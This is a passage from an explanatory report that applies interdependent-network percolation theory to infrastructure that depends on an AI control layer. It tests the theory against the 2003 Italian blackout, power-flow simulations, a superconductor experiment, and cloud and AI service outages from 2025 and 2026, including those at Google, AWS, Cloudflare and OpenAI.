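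where r is the normal rate, y is the state of the other network nearby (1 when it works fully), and α measures how strongly repairs depend on it. The networks recover from moderate damage, but after a large enough shock they can remain stuck in a collapsed state that Danziger and Barabási compare to a "catch 22", with each needing the other to work first. Of the values they tried, only full dependence (α = 1) reproduced the shape of the slowdown in the outage data.

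For example, two random graphs might have five links per node and faults that normally keep 1 per cent of the nodes down. If α = 1, the published equation implies that they recover from any shock that leaves more than about 20 per cent of each network undamaged. After a larger shock, neither network has a giant component to support the other's repairs, and both stay down.

The trap disappears if just 1 per cent of normal repair capacity does not depend on the other network. If repairs normally took four hours on average, two completely failed networks would still need a little over four days before repairs began to speed up. For power and AI, this independent capacity could be a few crews with radios, paper maps and authority to switch equipment by hand.

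### Acting while a cascade runs

Many cascade models still leave out repairs. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (Ganbold, Webster and Roy, 2026) simulates power and communications in detail but leaves restoration times to future work. Studies that do model repairs suggest several ways to use a grace period.

The time available for repair may be longer than one battery life, because cascades near the threshold pass through a slow plateau. *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (2025) analyses the length of this plateau. If each round of failures began only after eight-hour batteries ran out, twenty rounds would take almost a week.

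In *Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (2015), crews repair failed nodes at the edge of the giant component, partly because they can bring equipment through the part that still works. *Strategy for stopping failure cascades in interdependent networks* (La Rocca, Stanley and Braunstein, 2018) proposes reconnecting isolated pieces to the giant component during the cascade, to prevent complete collapse or at least limit the damage.

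Repairs may not last if they are made in the wrong place. In *Enhancing robustness of interdependent network under recovery based on a two-layer-protection strategy*, restored nodes outside the largest cluster fail again and cause their partners to fail too. Temporary support has a similar weakness. *Operational resilience* (2015) models backup suppliers that each support one node for a limited time. When that support ends, any node whose normal supplier is still down fails again, and the cascade resumes. A utility that lends out mobile generators should therefore check that a site's own supply has returned before removing one.

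These results partly reflect the rule that only the giant component works. *Eradicating Catastrophic Collapse in Interdependent Networks via Reinforced Nodes* (2016) relaxes that rule by adding reinforced nodes, which can keep their cluster running when it is cut off from the giant component. In its calculations and simulations, reinforcing a small fraction of nodes was enough to prevent abrupt collapse. A substation with its own gas turbine could serve as a reinforced node for a town, but a battery that supplies only one building could not, because it doesn't power the buildings around it.

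### What can replace lost AI decisions

If a bad update stops the AI layer, generators at the data centres make no difference. The grace period then depends entirely on what the outer networks have in reserve. If the cause is a power cut, the data centres' backup time is added to the time the outer networks can run on their own. For example, if a port can work for eight hours on its last plan and the data centre serving it has fuel for twelve, a blackout at the data centre would have to last twenty hours before it stopped the port.

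A stored schedule is the closest equivalent to a battery, but how long it stays usable depends on events. A plan for running power stations tomorrow might last all day in calm weather but only an hour if a storm arrives early. The same storm could also disable the AI layer, so the schedule may expire soonest in the outages when the operator most needs it. Stored decisions hardly help with real-time control. If they stay valid for one minute and AI outages last four hours on average, more than 99 per cent of outages outlast them.

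Real-time uses therefore need a simpler controller on site that can take over for as long as necessary. *6G Resilience*, a white paper on future mobile networks by Alves, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), describes substation controllers that could regulate voltage and isolate faults within milliseconds after losing contact with central systems, and a hospital whose private network keeps monitoring patients when it can't reach its central computers. These are design examples rather than test results, and the paper notes that local computing needs its own stable power supply. During a blackout, a local controller with a four-hour battery can take over for at most four hours.

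Trained staff can handle situations that a simple controller cannot, but a company usually employs only enough of them for ordinary faults, not for the loss of AI everywhere at once. In the invented grid of 1,000 substations, q is 0.03 only if crews can take over at 270 of the 300 AI-controlled substations at the same time. If the company had only enough people to run 90 at once, 210 would have no working fallback and q would be 0.21. A drill at one substation would not reveal the shortage.

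## Simulations of real infrastructure and laboratory experiments

Percolation thresholds are useful for an AI layer only if real infrastructure fails roughly as the theory assumes. The theory's original example was the blackout of 28 September 2003, which cut power to mainland Italy and Sicily.

### The Italian blackout

The founding 2010 paper illustrated its cascade on a map of Italian servers and power stations, starting with the removal of one station. *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?* (Son, Grassberger and Paczuski, 2011) summarises the explanation. Communications nodes presumably failed for lack of power, more power stations then failed for lack of information, and this repeated until the whole grid was down. But linking each server to the nearest station was a modelling choice, so the map doesn't show which station supplied a given server,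 or whether any station needed a server to keep running.

UCTE, the association of grid operators in continental Europe, conducted the official inquiry. Its *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes a failure that developed within the power system. At 03:01 electricity jumped from a Swiss high-voltage line to a tree, and the line shut down. A protective device blocked its reconnection because the two ends were too far out of phase. Other lines took over its load, and one of them could withstand the resulting overload for only about 15 minutes.

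The Swiss control centre had one operator on shift, and the inquiry found that operators did not know about this time limit. At 03:11 the centre phoned its Italian counterpart and asked it to cut imports by 300 megawatts. Italy had made the cut by 03:21, but it was too small. At 03:25 the overloaded line also hit a tree and failed, probably because heat had made it sag. The remaining lines into Italy disconnected about 12 seconds later. Generators shut down one after another, and the Italian grid collapsed within two and a half minutes.

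The inquiry lists four main reasons: the failure to reconnect the first line, the operators' lack of urgency and inadequate request, electrical instability in Italy, and tree-cutting practices. None is a failure of a communications network. The phone call went through, but the operators requested too little. Italy was using about 3,500 megawatts to pump water into storage, and according to the inquiry, the appropriate response was to shut down those pumps. The inadequate request is closer to bad advice than to an outage, so percolation models cannot represent it. An AI system that calculated the time limit and recommended stopping the pumps might have prevented the blackout.

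*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) cites reports that communications failures did hamper the restoration, which took until 21:40 in Sicily. It points out that this made the blackout longer, whereas the percolation account implies that such failures made it wider. The Italian case is therefore better evidence for the recovery coupling that Danziger and Barabási describe than for a cascade between two networks.

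### Replacing connectivity with power flows

When a power line fails, its load shifts to every parallel route at once, so the next line to overload may be far away. Korkali and colleagues note that many successive outages in a 1996 blackout in the western United States were hundreds of miles apart. Most percolation research does not model this shift in load. Of the 31 infrastructure studies that Mahabadi and colleagues reviewed, 27 modelled only topology, meaning which nodes are linked.

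Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much this omission matters. They used 40 areas of the eastern US grid, each with 336 to 1,473 nodes, and a standard test grid with 300 nodes. They removed up to ten nodes from each, at random or in order of importance, and calculated connectivity loss, the share of generators that an average node can no longer reach. They also simulated the resulting blackout, rerouting power after each failure and disconnecting overloaded lines until no overloads remained.

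Removing ten random nodes blacked out 20 per cent of demand on average, although ten nodes made up at most about 3 per cent of any of these networks. Removing the ten that carried the most power blacked out 72 per cent, and removing the ten that carried the least blacked out 5 per cent.

Connectivity loss poorly predicted the size of individual blackouts. The correlation between the two was 0.48 across all simulations and only 0.21 for random failures, which most percolation studies assume. Connectivity loss roughly indicated the smallest blackout to expect, but many disturbances with a loss below 10 per cent caused very large blackouts. A percolation threshold may therefore overestimate how much damage a grid can withstand.

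The general trends were more consistent. By every measure, attacks on important nodes did more damage than random failures. But which nodes were most important depended on the measure. They were the nodes on the largest number of shortest paths when damage was measured by path lengths, those with the most links when it was measured by connectivity loss, and those carrying the most power in the blackout simulations. A utility deciding which substations should be first to get a fallback for their AI would need to consider power flows as well as the number of links.

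### When coupling power and communications helps

Korkali and colleagues compared five types of network, each with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links to match a model of the Polish grid. They first ran a simple model in which a node fails when too many of its neighbours have failed, then a power-flow model. The networks ranked in nearly the same order in both, with lattices the most fragile, the Polish grid only slightly better, and scale-free networks the most robust. This suggests that percolation theory can help compare layouts even when its thresholds are wrong.

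They then coupled the grid to a communications network. The Polish grid has an average degree of about 2.42, just below the minimum for two fully coupled random graphs. But real control networks tend to follow the power lines they serve, so the researchers made the communications network by copying the grid and randomly rewiring 10 per cent of the copy's links.

Every simulated minute, a control centre used the communications network to collect measurements from the grid nodes it could reach, then calculated the smallest cuts in demand and generation that would relieve overloaded lines. Korkali and colleagues tested three designs and compared them with the percolation model from the 2010 paper.

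| Model | When a grid node loses power | When its communications node fails | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percolation | Its communications node fails | The grid node fails | Less robust |
| Vulnerable design | Its communications node fails | Generators and customers there disconnect at once | Less robust |
| Intermediate design | The chance that its communications node fails equals the share of local demand lost | The grid node runs without central control | More robust |
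| Ideal design | Its communications node runs on batteries | The grid node runs without central control | More robust |

For each level of coupling, the researchers ran 1,000 simulations in which 5 per cent of the nodes failed at random, and counted how often the grid could still serve at least half of its demand. Full coupling was best in the intermediate and ideal designs, but no coupling was best in the vulnerable design, as in the percolation model. In an earlier version of the study, *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014), Korkali, Veneman and colleagues reported that coupling did only slight harm in the vulnerable design when they measured the average share of demand served.

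This reversal comes partly from how q is defined. Korkali and colleagues use q for the share of grid nodes connected to the communications network, whether or not those nodes can work without it. For the AI layer, q counts only nodes that would fail without their support. By that definition, the intermediate and ideal designs have no dependency links from communications to power, however many connections they have. Percolation theory would correctly predict that losing communications does not directly disable the grid in those designs, but it cannot represent the benefit of better control. Valdez and colleagues make the same distinction in their review, where coupling strengthens the grid if a power station can survive losing its control unit and weakens it otherwise.

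An AI layer could provide the same benefit by finding better ways to relieve overloads. More AI could reduce blackouts if substations return to conventional control when the AI stops. If they disconnect instead, the percolation results are a better guide.

However, the simulation's assumptions favour central control. The control centre always chooses the best action from the data it has, so a faulty model or a malicious instruction never makes matters worse. The limits on each power line also stay the same regardless of the amount of coupling. In practice, a company with better control might run its lines closer to their limits, reducing the safety margin. UCTE reports that growing electricity trade had already pushed European operators towards doing this before 2003.

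The best level of coupling can also lie between the extremes. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) examined networks that can pass load to each other, such as two connected power grids. An intermediate number of connections best suppressed the largest cascades but made small ones more common. These connections carry load, so they are more like connectivity links than dependency links, and the result doesn't give a best value for q.

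### Coupled networks that collapse smoothly

Son and colleagues challenged the claim that coupling generally makes a collapse more abrupt. They confirmed the jump for two random graphs but found none for two lattices. The lattices shared the same nodes, but the researchers deleted links from each independently, so a node could have different neighbours in the two networks. They then removed nodes at random and measured the largest group of nodes that was connected in both lattices.

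Just above the threshold, the size of the giant component is proportional to (p − p_c)^β, and a β of 0 would mean a jump. Son and colleagues measured a β of 0.172 for the coupled lattices, compared with 5/36, or 0.139, for a single lattice, so the coupled lattices collapsed slightly less sharply. The difference would be hard for an operator to notice. Each time p moves ten times closer to the threshold, the coupled lattices lose about 33 per cent of their remaining giant component and the single lattice loses about 27 per cent.

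A smooth collapse can still happen very early. When each lattice kept 60 per cent of its links, the giant component vanished after losing only about 4 per cent of the nodes. When each kept 90 per cent, it vanished after losing about 35 per cent.

The earlier lattice models that collapsed abruptly had long dependency links, whereas Son and colleagues gave each node the same position in both networks. Their result applies best to an AI system located at the substation it controls, and gives little reassurance about a substation that relies on a distant data centre.

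Radicchi (2015), in *Percolation in real interdependent networks*, studied the effect of overlap, which occurs when a link joins the same two nodes in both networks. His method separates the links found in both networks from those found only in network A or only in network B. In its simplest form, the chance that a node works is

s = p[S_AB + (1 − S_AB)S_A S_B].

Here S_AB is the chance that at least one shared link leads to the giant component, and S_A and S_B are the corresponding chances for links found in only one network. One such shared link is enough to connect a node in both networks. Without one, the node needs a working link in A and another in B. The pair shrinks smoothly, much like a single network, when nodes are connected mainly through shared links, but collapses abruptly when shared links connect few of them.

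Radicchi showed this by shuffling the node labels in one of two identical random graphs. As he shuffled more labels, the collapse changed from smooth to abrupt, with a mixture of the two in between.

He then tested real networks. Those of human proteins and of a small worm's nervous system shrank smoothly, even though shared links made up less than 10 per cent of the total in five of the six pairs he examined. A few well-placed shared links were apparently enough to prevent a jump. Pairs of US airline networks did jump, but less dramatically than random graphs, because the major airports were connected to one another in both networks.

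The overlap between an AI layer and the networks it controls would depend on who built the layer. A utility's own control network often follows its power lines, but a cloud company has less reason to lay fibre between data centres along the same routes. Abrupt collapse is therefore the more cautious assumption for a cloud-based hub. Coupling still weakened the grid and communications network in the Polish study's percolation model, even though the two shared about 90 per cent of their links.

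### A laboratory test with superconductors

Gross and colleagues note that researchers could not verify the theory on real infrastructure, because nobody can repeatedly damage a national grid to test it. They describe a laboratory system that stands in for real infrastructure. Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues built that system for *Interdependent Superconducting Networks* (2022) from two thin networks of indium oxide, which loses its electrical resistance below about 3 kelvin, or roughly −270 °C. They stacked the networks with a layer of aluminium oxide in between that conducts heat but not electricity.

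When the researchers warmed each network separately, its resistance returned gradually, and cooling it reversed the change along the same curve. When they ran currents of about 15 microamperes or more through both networks at once, both lost their superconductivity abruptly and at the same temperature. The researchers had to cool the networks below that temperature to restore it.

The current paths within each network act as connectivity links, and the heat passing between the networks acts as the dependency links. When a small region of one network stops superconducting, it heats the region directly above or below it in the other network. If that region also stops superconducting, current in the second network shifts to other paths and overloads some of them. The overloaded regions then heat their counterparts in the first network, and the process repeats.

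As in percolation theory, the outcome depended on the strength of the coupling. With weak currents, the two networks changed smoothly and almost independently, while with moderate currents the weaker network changed smoothly at first and then jumped. The researchers' computer model of the experiment also reproduced the slow plateau that precedes collapse in percolation models. Gross and colleagues report that each round of switching during the plateau set off another of roughly the same size, so the cascade neither died out nor accelerated.

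The experiment is strong evidence that feedback between two networks can turn a gradual change into an abrupt one. It does not measure how strong that feedback is between data centres and substations. The superconductors had no batteries, repair crews or manual controls, and the researchers chose materials that passed heat easily between the networks, whereas a power company would try to stop failures from crossing.

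The effect of distance also depends on what carries the dependency. *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks* (Yadid, Gross and colleagues, 2026) simulated similar materials with a model calibrated to experiments. The simulations produced the same three kinds of collapse as lattices with short, medium and long dependency links. But long-range coupling could help the material stay superconducting as it warmed, while it makes the lattice models more fragile. Heat weakens as it spreads, so a distant region receives little of it. A substation that can't work without instructions needs them just as much when the controller is 1,000 kilometres away as when it is ten, so the lattice models are probably a better guide to AI dependencies.

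### Nodes that still partly work

Percolation theory treats each node as either working or failed, but much of what an AI layer does would fall between those states. If 40 per cent of a network's nodes dropped to half capacity, the network would lose 20 per cent of its capacity, but a percolation model would show a loss of either zero or 40 per cent.

In their 2026 simulation of a power grid and its communications network, Ganbold and colleagues allow each component to work fully, work at a reduced level or fail. Rules specify how each component's state depends on the states of other components. For example, a communications component might need both power from a substation and a connection to the rest of its network.

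To choose realistic starting damage, they analysed nearly 1.4 million US outage records from 2015 to 2023 and grouped the counties that repeatedly had severe outages into 21 regions. They applied each region's pattern to a standard test grid with 118 power nodes, disrupting up to ten of them at the start, and ran it 30 times.

The type of damage differed greatly between regions. The Eastern Seaboard pattern left many components working at a reduced level, while the Gulf Coast pattern caused more components to fail completely, especially in communications. Part of this difference comes from the set-up, in which power nodes started as failed if the region's severity score was at least 0.70 and at a reduced level otherwise. The Eastern Seaboard's score was about 0.61 in the published data, so a cut-off of 0.60 would have made its starting damage much worse.

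In the most affected regions, communications components failed at about 2.5 times the rate of power nodes. In a fully coupled percolation model, the two rates would be equal because paired nodes always fail together. If an AI layer depended on its power supply more than the grid depended on AI, its components might also fail at a higher rate than power nodes.

The simulation also ranked components for protection differently than topology did. Twelve components appeared in both top-fifteen lists, but only two had the same rank in both. Protecting some communications nodes achieved almost nothing, probably because they sat on rings where traffic could travel in the other direction. Ganbold and colleagues caution that their test grid does not map the real US grid, so the results are not predictions for any particular utility.

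### Assumptions and test results

| Assumption | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failures passing between power and communications spread the 2003 blackout | Official inquiry in Italy | The main causes lay in the power system and its operation; communications failures reportedly slowed restoration |
| Connectivity shows how well a grid works | Power-flow simulations of 40 US grid areas and a test grid | Trends were similar, but the correlation with blackout size was only 0.48 |
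| A node fails when its support fails | Three designs for the Polish grid and its communications | Coupling did harm when this was true and helped when grid nodes could run without central control |
| Coupling makes collapse abrupt | Simulations of coupled random graphs and lattices | Random graphs jumped; lattices with shared node positions collapsed smoothly |
| Coupled networks have unrelated links | Biological and airline networks | Well-placed shared links made the collapse smooth or reduced the jump |
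| Feedback can turn a smooth change into a jump | Two superconducting networks coupled by heat | Confirmed when the coupling was strong |
| Long-range dependencies make a system more fragile | Calibrated model of heat-coupled superconductors | Long-range coupling could have the opposite effect, because heat weakens with distance |
| Every node either works or fails | Power and communications simulation with a reduced-operation state | Some regional outages mostly reduced operation instead of causing complete failure |

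## Cloud and software outages that reached many sectors

When a software fault disables a large cloud or network company, thousands of organisations lose the same support at the same moment. The effects are a rough test of how strongly those organisations were coupled to the company, a test nobody could run by deliberately switching off a national supplier. These companies occupy the hub's position, although they are not AI control layers, and some of them host the AI services that such a layer would need.

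Five facts about each outage matter for the model: how much of the hub failed, which customers stopped operating and which only slowed down, how long the outage lasted, what fallback worked, and whether any damage spread back to the hub.

### Bad data that reached every region

Service Control, the Google Cloud system that checks requests from customers' software against quotas and other policies, failed in all regions at once on 12 June 2025. Google had installed new code one region at a time, which should have limited any fault to a small part of the system. But the faulty part never ran during the rollout, because only a certain kind of policy change would trigger it, according to the incident report that Willison (2025) quotes.

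Such a change entered Google's policy database at about 10:45 Pacific time, with some fields accidentally blank, and the database copied it around the world within seconds. According to ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, the code then tried to use data that did not exist and crashed. Google had rolled out the code gradually, but not the data that triggered the crash. In its report, which Ventrata reposted for its own customers, Google wrote that a feature flag, a switch that turns new code on for a few projects at a time, would have exposed the fault in testing.

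BTW Media reports that during Google's outage, servers and data streams already in use largely kept working, but customers widely lost the ability to inspect, change, enlarge or recover them. Engineers call the part of a system that does the work the data plane and the part that manages it the control plane. In this case, p stayed close to 1 for much of the data plane but fell to nearly zero for much of the control plane, so the two need separate values of p.

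Customers that needed the failed functions had no such protection. A security service described in Palo Alto Networks' *App-ID Cloud Engine (ACE)* (2025) was down in all regions for about three hours. Persona's *Widespread platform outage due to Google Cloud issues* (2025) lists identity verification among the affected functions. A bank that used Persona to check new customers would have had to stop opening accounts or find another way to check them, but it could have kept serving existing customers.

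Google recovered by bypassing the quota check. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, which relays the company's first analysis, reports that most regions recovered in under two hours. One American region took much longer because its policy database became overloaded.

Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a similar failure five months later. Its machine-learning model estimates whether a person or a program sent each request, and customers can use the resulting scores to block bots. A file lists the traits, called features, that the model uses. Attackers change their tactics quickly, so Cloudflare rebuilds the file every few minutes and sends it to every machine in its network.

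Cloudflare (2025) reports that on 18 November 2025 a change to database permissions made the query that builds a feature file return duplicate entries. The file normally held about 60 features. The duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200, and the program that routes traffic crashed.

Engineers were making the permissions change gradually, so for a while the query produced a good or a bad file depending on which part of the database it ran on. The network recovered and failed again every few minutes, which led the team to suspect an attack. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, coincidentally went down at the same time.

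Cloudflare was running two versions of its routing program, and the same bad file affected them differently. The new version returned errors, while the old one kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots also blocked many real visitors, and customers who ignored the scores noticed nothing. Running two versions partly protected some customers despite the shared file.

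Both outages were common-mode failures, like the CrowdStrike update of 2024, and both spread through data rather than code. Cloudflare's outage comes closest to a failure of an AI control layer, because a shared model was guiding real-time decisions for many organisations. A website can work without bot scores, so an operator asking whether the model was essential would have put q near zero. The dependency came from how the software responded when it could not load the model's file. An audit of AI uses would have to test that response, because listing the uses would not reveal it.

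The fallbacks that worked at Cloudflare were mostly partial. Its email security service kept processing messages but caught less spam. At 13:05 UTC engineers switched two internal services from the new routing program to the older one, which reduced errors before anyone had fixed the file. But most customers could not log in to the dashboard where they manage their settings, because the login page needed another Cloudflare service that had failed. That would have made it harder for some of them to route their traffic elsewhere.

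Companies that did improvise took on other risks. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, suggested that they check whether staff had moved work to personal devices or set up new supplier accounts "just for now". These workarounds can keep an office running during a short outage, but they can also leave security holes that last for years.

### A fault that spread through one region

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began with a problem in one DNS record in Northern Virginia. DNS translates names into network addresses, and software used this record to find DynamoDB, a database in which many other AWS services keep their own working data.

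AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the record became empty. One program writes plans that list the machines to receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of a second program, each in a different availability zone, apply those plans. Each copy checks once, before it starts applying a plan, that the plan is newer than the one in use.

That night one copy ran unusually slowly. While it worked through its list, a second copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the newer plan with its own because it was relying on an outdated check. The second copy deleted that plan as obsolete, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. None of the three copies could repair the record, so staff had to repair it by hand.

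AWS runs three copies so that updates can continue if one fails. But this fault could happen only because more than one copy was running, and it stopped all three. Redundancy that protects against simple breakdowns can introduce rarer faults in how the parts interact.

The failure then propagated from one AWS service to the next. Times in the table are Pacific.

| Time | What failed | Why |
|---|---|---|
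| 23:48 | DynamoDB | Its address record was empty |
| 23:48–02:24 | The system that manages physical servers | Its regular checks needed DynamoDB, so its registrations of servers began to expire |
| 02:25–05:28 | The same system | DynamoDB was back, but registrations expired faster than the system could renew them |
| 05:28–10:36 | Network set-up for new servers | A backlog of changes had built up overnight |
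| 05:30–14:09 | Load balancers, which share traffic among servers | Health checks failed on new servers without a working network connection, and automatic rules also removed healthy capacity |
| 07:04–11:27 | Lambda, which runs customers' short programs | The health-check failures shut down some of its servers, and it could not start enough new ones |

These are dependency links like those in the percolation models, except that several passed on a delay or a shortage instead of a complete failure. The effects also reached communications, where some callers to call centres that run on Amazon Connect heard busy tones or silence.

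Servers already running when the outage began kept running. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use those, although changes took a long time to pass to and from Virginia. Like the Google outage, this one most affected customers who needed to start something new. A grid operator with AI already running on rented servers might have noticed little if the software did not use DynamoDB or need extra capacity that morning.

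AWS now has 39 regions, so if each counts equally, losing one leaves p at 0.97, far above the threshold of any star considered earlier. For a customer with everything in Virginia, p was much lower. The other regions also depended partly on Virginia. For about an hour and a half, some customers in every region could not query Redshift, a data-analysis service, because a defect made it look up their user groups in Virginia.

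AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but a system that looks up customers' accounts began to return invalid answers. AWS had designed the site to skip that system if a request to it failed, but an invalid answer did not count as a failure, so the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. A substation that returns to conventional control when its AI stops responding could fail in the same way if the AI kept responding but sent bad instructions.

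### AI services that failed on the same morning

An outage in July 2026 showed how a failure in another network can reach the AI layer at the hub. OpenAI reported that on 23 July a maintenance system at one of its infrastructure providers applied routine work to more network devices than intended and removed the routes that carried traffic into and out of a region. ChatGPT, the Codex coding tool and OpenAI's service for other companies' software returned errors because some requests could not reach the systems they needed, although the models themselves had not failed.

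OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic to other regions after about an hour. The provider reversed the change and service recovered, but its automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic then switched on in additional regions and dropped traffic there, spreading the disruption from one region to several. OpenAI has since set out to extend its ability to run from several regions.

Six weeks later, on 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the same morning. Walker (2026) wrote in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages were common but that it was unusual for all three to fail at once. The table takes the providers' explanations from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and the times from two sites that copy status notices, IsDown (*Elevated errors for multiple models*, 2026) and Pulsetic (*Elevated errors across ChatGPT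 and Codex*, 2026).

| Service | Disruption (UTC) | Provider's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | First notice at 13:26, over by 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| ChatGPT and Codex | Began about 14:43, incident closed at 16:55 | A routing error, then a second period of errors |
| Grok | Up to about three and a half hours, around the same time | An outage at a data centre in Memphis |

The ChatGPT, Claude and Grok outages therefore did overlap, and those of Claude and Grok may have shared a cause. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners", and Anthropic, which makes Claude, rents computing capacity from the same group. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) puts the rent for the Colossus 1 data centre at $1.25 billion a month and reports that SpaceX had technical trouble using it for Grok. Colossus 1 is in Memphis, so a single fault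 may have hit both services. Nobody has confirmed this, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the providers identified no common cause.

Three AI services could plausibly fail at the same time by coincidence. Suppose each service has one three-hour disruption a week. If these came at random times, all three would overlap about once in twenty years. If they all fell within the same fifty working hours each week, when demand is high and engineers release changes, they would overlap about once every two years. AI services do have unrelated faults. In March 2026, OpenAI lost model capacity for half an hour when a scheduling system carried out a large batch of queued actions at once. Two days after the July network failure, OpenAI broke an internal service with an incompatible configuration update.

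Whatever happened on 3 September, the rental shows that two rival vendors can depend on one data centre, so a company that chose Claude and kept Grok as its backup may not have an independent backup. A backup vendor also needs spare capacity, just as a backup region does. If two of three equal vendors failed, the last would have to handle three times its usual load. Customers who rely on each other's main vendor as a backup are counting on capacity that may not exist.

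### The slow restart

In four of these outages, engineers dealt with the original fault long before service returned to normal. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) gives the total time for Google, and the other times come from the providers.

| Outage | Original fault dealt with | Full recovery | What held up the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Within 2 h in most regions | 7 h 27 min | An overloaded database in one region, then backlogs |
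| AWS, October 2025 | 2 h 37 min | 14 h 32 min | Queues of servers to register and connect |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 h 2 min | 5 h 38 min | Services that needed restarting, and a rush of logins |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 3 h 32 min | 6 h 42 min | Automatic defences that dropped traffic |

At AWS, the restart took more than four fifths of the total time, and some Redshift customers waited over 28 hours. The registration system's queue was so long that each batch of work expired before the system could finish it. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted the system in parts.

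This affects how an operator should choose a grace period. Under the earlier formula for effective coupling, an eight-hour reserve would fail to cover about 5 per cent of outages if repairs averaged 2.6 hours, the time AWS needed to restore the address record, and 58 per cent if they averaged 14.5 hours, the time until everything worked. For most customers, the right figure lies between the two and depends on which services they use.

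The restarts also show that an outage can harm the hub again without a dependency loop, because customers, unlike the failed nodes in percolation models, keep retrying. After Cloudflare corrected its file, a backlog of login attempts and repeated requests slowed the dashboard and reduced its availability for about fifty minutes. If an AI layer restarted after several hours, thousands of controllers might request new instructions and send their stored measurements at once. Operators could spread the load by having each controller wait a random time before reconnecting, as long as its local fallback could run for those extra minutes.

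### The outages of November 2026

From 11 to 17 November 2026, large outages came so close together that many people suspected a single cause. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) lists six of them.

| Date | Organisation | Effect | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | Email, Teams and Copilot down for nearly 24 hours, in 74 countries and territories | A software bug introduced in July |
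| 13 November | Workday | More than 10,000 companies affected | An unintended connection between its disaster-recovery system and its live databases |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | All US departures halted; 12,462 flights cancelled | Overloaded routers |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Departures delayed | An outage that kept final aircraft weights from pilots |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Customers unable to log in or move money for much of the day | A software bug in its own hardware systems |
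| 17 November | Apple | Apple Pay, iCloud and other services disrupted | An internal update |

Officials and companies found no evidence that the outages were linked. Some of the affected systems ran in a public cloud, some in a company's own data centre and some on old air-traffic equipment. The outages are not evidence of a hub failure, because no single supplier was responsible for them all.

Some of the outages on the list spread. Microsoft's bug spread worldwide when safeguards meant to contain regional problems failed. JPMorgan's problems also affected customers of other banks who were sending money to or from Chase. But there is no evidence that Microsoft's bug grounded any aircraft or that the FAA's outage stopped any payments.

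AI may still have made such a week more likely. *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said AI tools were finding flaws at "breakneck" speed and that fear of attack was forcing the company to deploy fixes almost at once, with less testing than before. It also relays a reporter's observation that companies now install fixes midweek that they would once have left for a weekend night.

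Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, cites experts who blame most of the failures on attempts to fix flaws that AI had found, and a columnist who thinks the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence". The reported causes only partly support the experts' view. Apple's update may have been a security fix, and a rushed change may have set off Microsoft's old bug. Workday's misconnected backup looks like an ordinary mistake. Barmann traces the FAA failure to a newly installed router at a minor radar site in Arkansas, and reports that nobody could yet say whether it was faulty, badly set up or tampered with.

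Hurried patching can produce clusters of outages without causing every outage in them. Suppose outages large enough for national news occur independently, at an average of one a week. A week with six or more would then come about once every 32 years. If patching doubled the average to two, such a week would come about once every 14 months. The outages would still be independent, with no dependency link or shared flaw between them.

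### What the outages imply about coupling

The cloud and network outages reached many organisations, but none is known to have cut off anyone's electricity. This fits the earlier estimates that q is low for physical services. It also fits a higher q with long grace periods, because a power company that could run for eight hours on its last schedule would also have seemed unaffected by a three-hour outage. Only a longer outage would distinguish the two explanations, and the Microsoft outage comes closest to doing so. Users lost Copilot, the company's AI assistant, for most of a day, along with their email, and nothing in Kerravala's account suggests that a physical service stopped because Copilot was unavailable. That supports a q near zero for AI that only gives advice.

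Aviation is the exception. Airliners can fly without the FAA's data network, but controllers can't safely let them all take off, so the fallback is to stop departures. United's pilots likewise had to wait for their final weights. A node can still count as failed in the model even if its fallback keeps people safe, and q for flight operations is high by this test. An AI layer that took over part of this work would inherit the dependency unless airlines and controllers kept another way to get the same information. A power grid can't use the same fallback, because a shutdown is what its operators are trying to prevent.

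None of the outages involved an AI layer with real-time control of physical equipment. Pendleton and colleagues contrast a failed AI model at a bank, which might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, with a failed control system at a utility, which might cut off power or water. The outages provide plenty of evidence about failures that lock people out of websites and accounts, but very little about failures of control. They still suggest where to look for hidden dependencies. At Google and AWS, much of what was already running stayed up, so a controller that needed the cloud only for changes would have been far safer than one that needed it for every decision.

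These are also famous cases, and providers choose which failures to explain. AWS promises a public summary only when an outage has a broad and significant effect on customers, such as a total loss of power or the failure of a large share of its management functions. Faults that its safeguards contained would seldom appear among these summaries, which makes clouds look more prone to wide failures than they are. The summaries also describe the provider's systems in detail but contain little about which hospitals, ports or banks stopped work, which may make the consequences look milder than they were.

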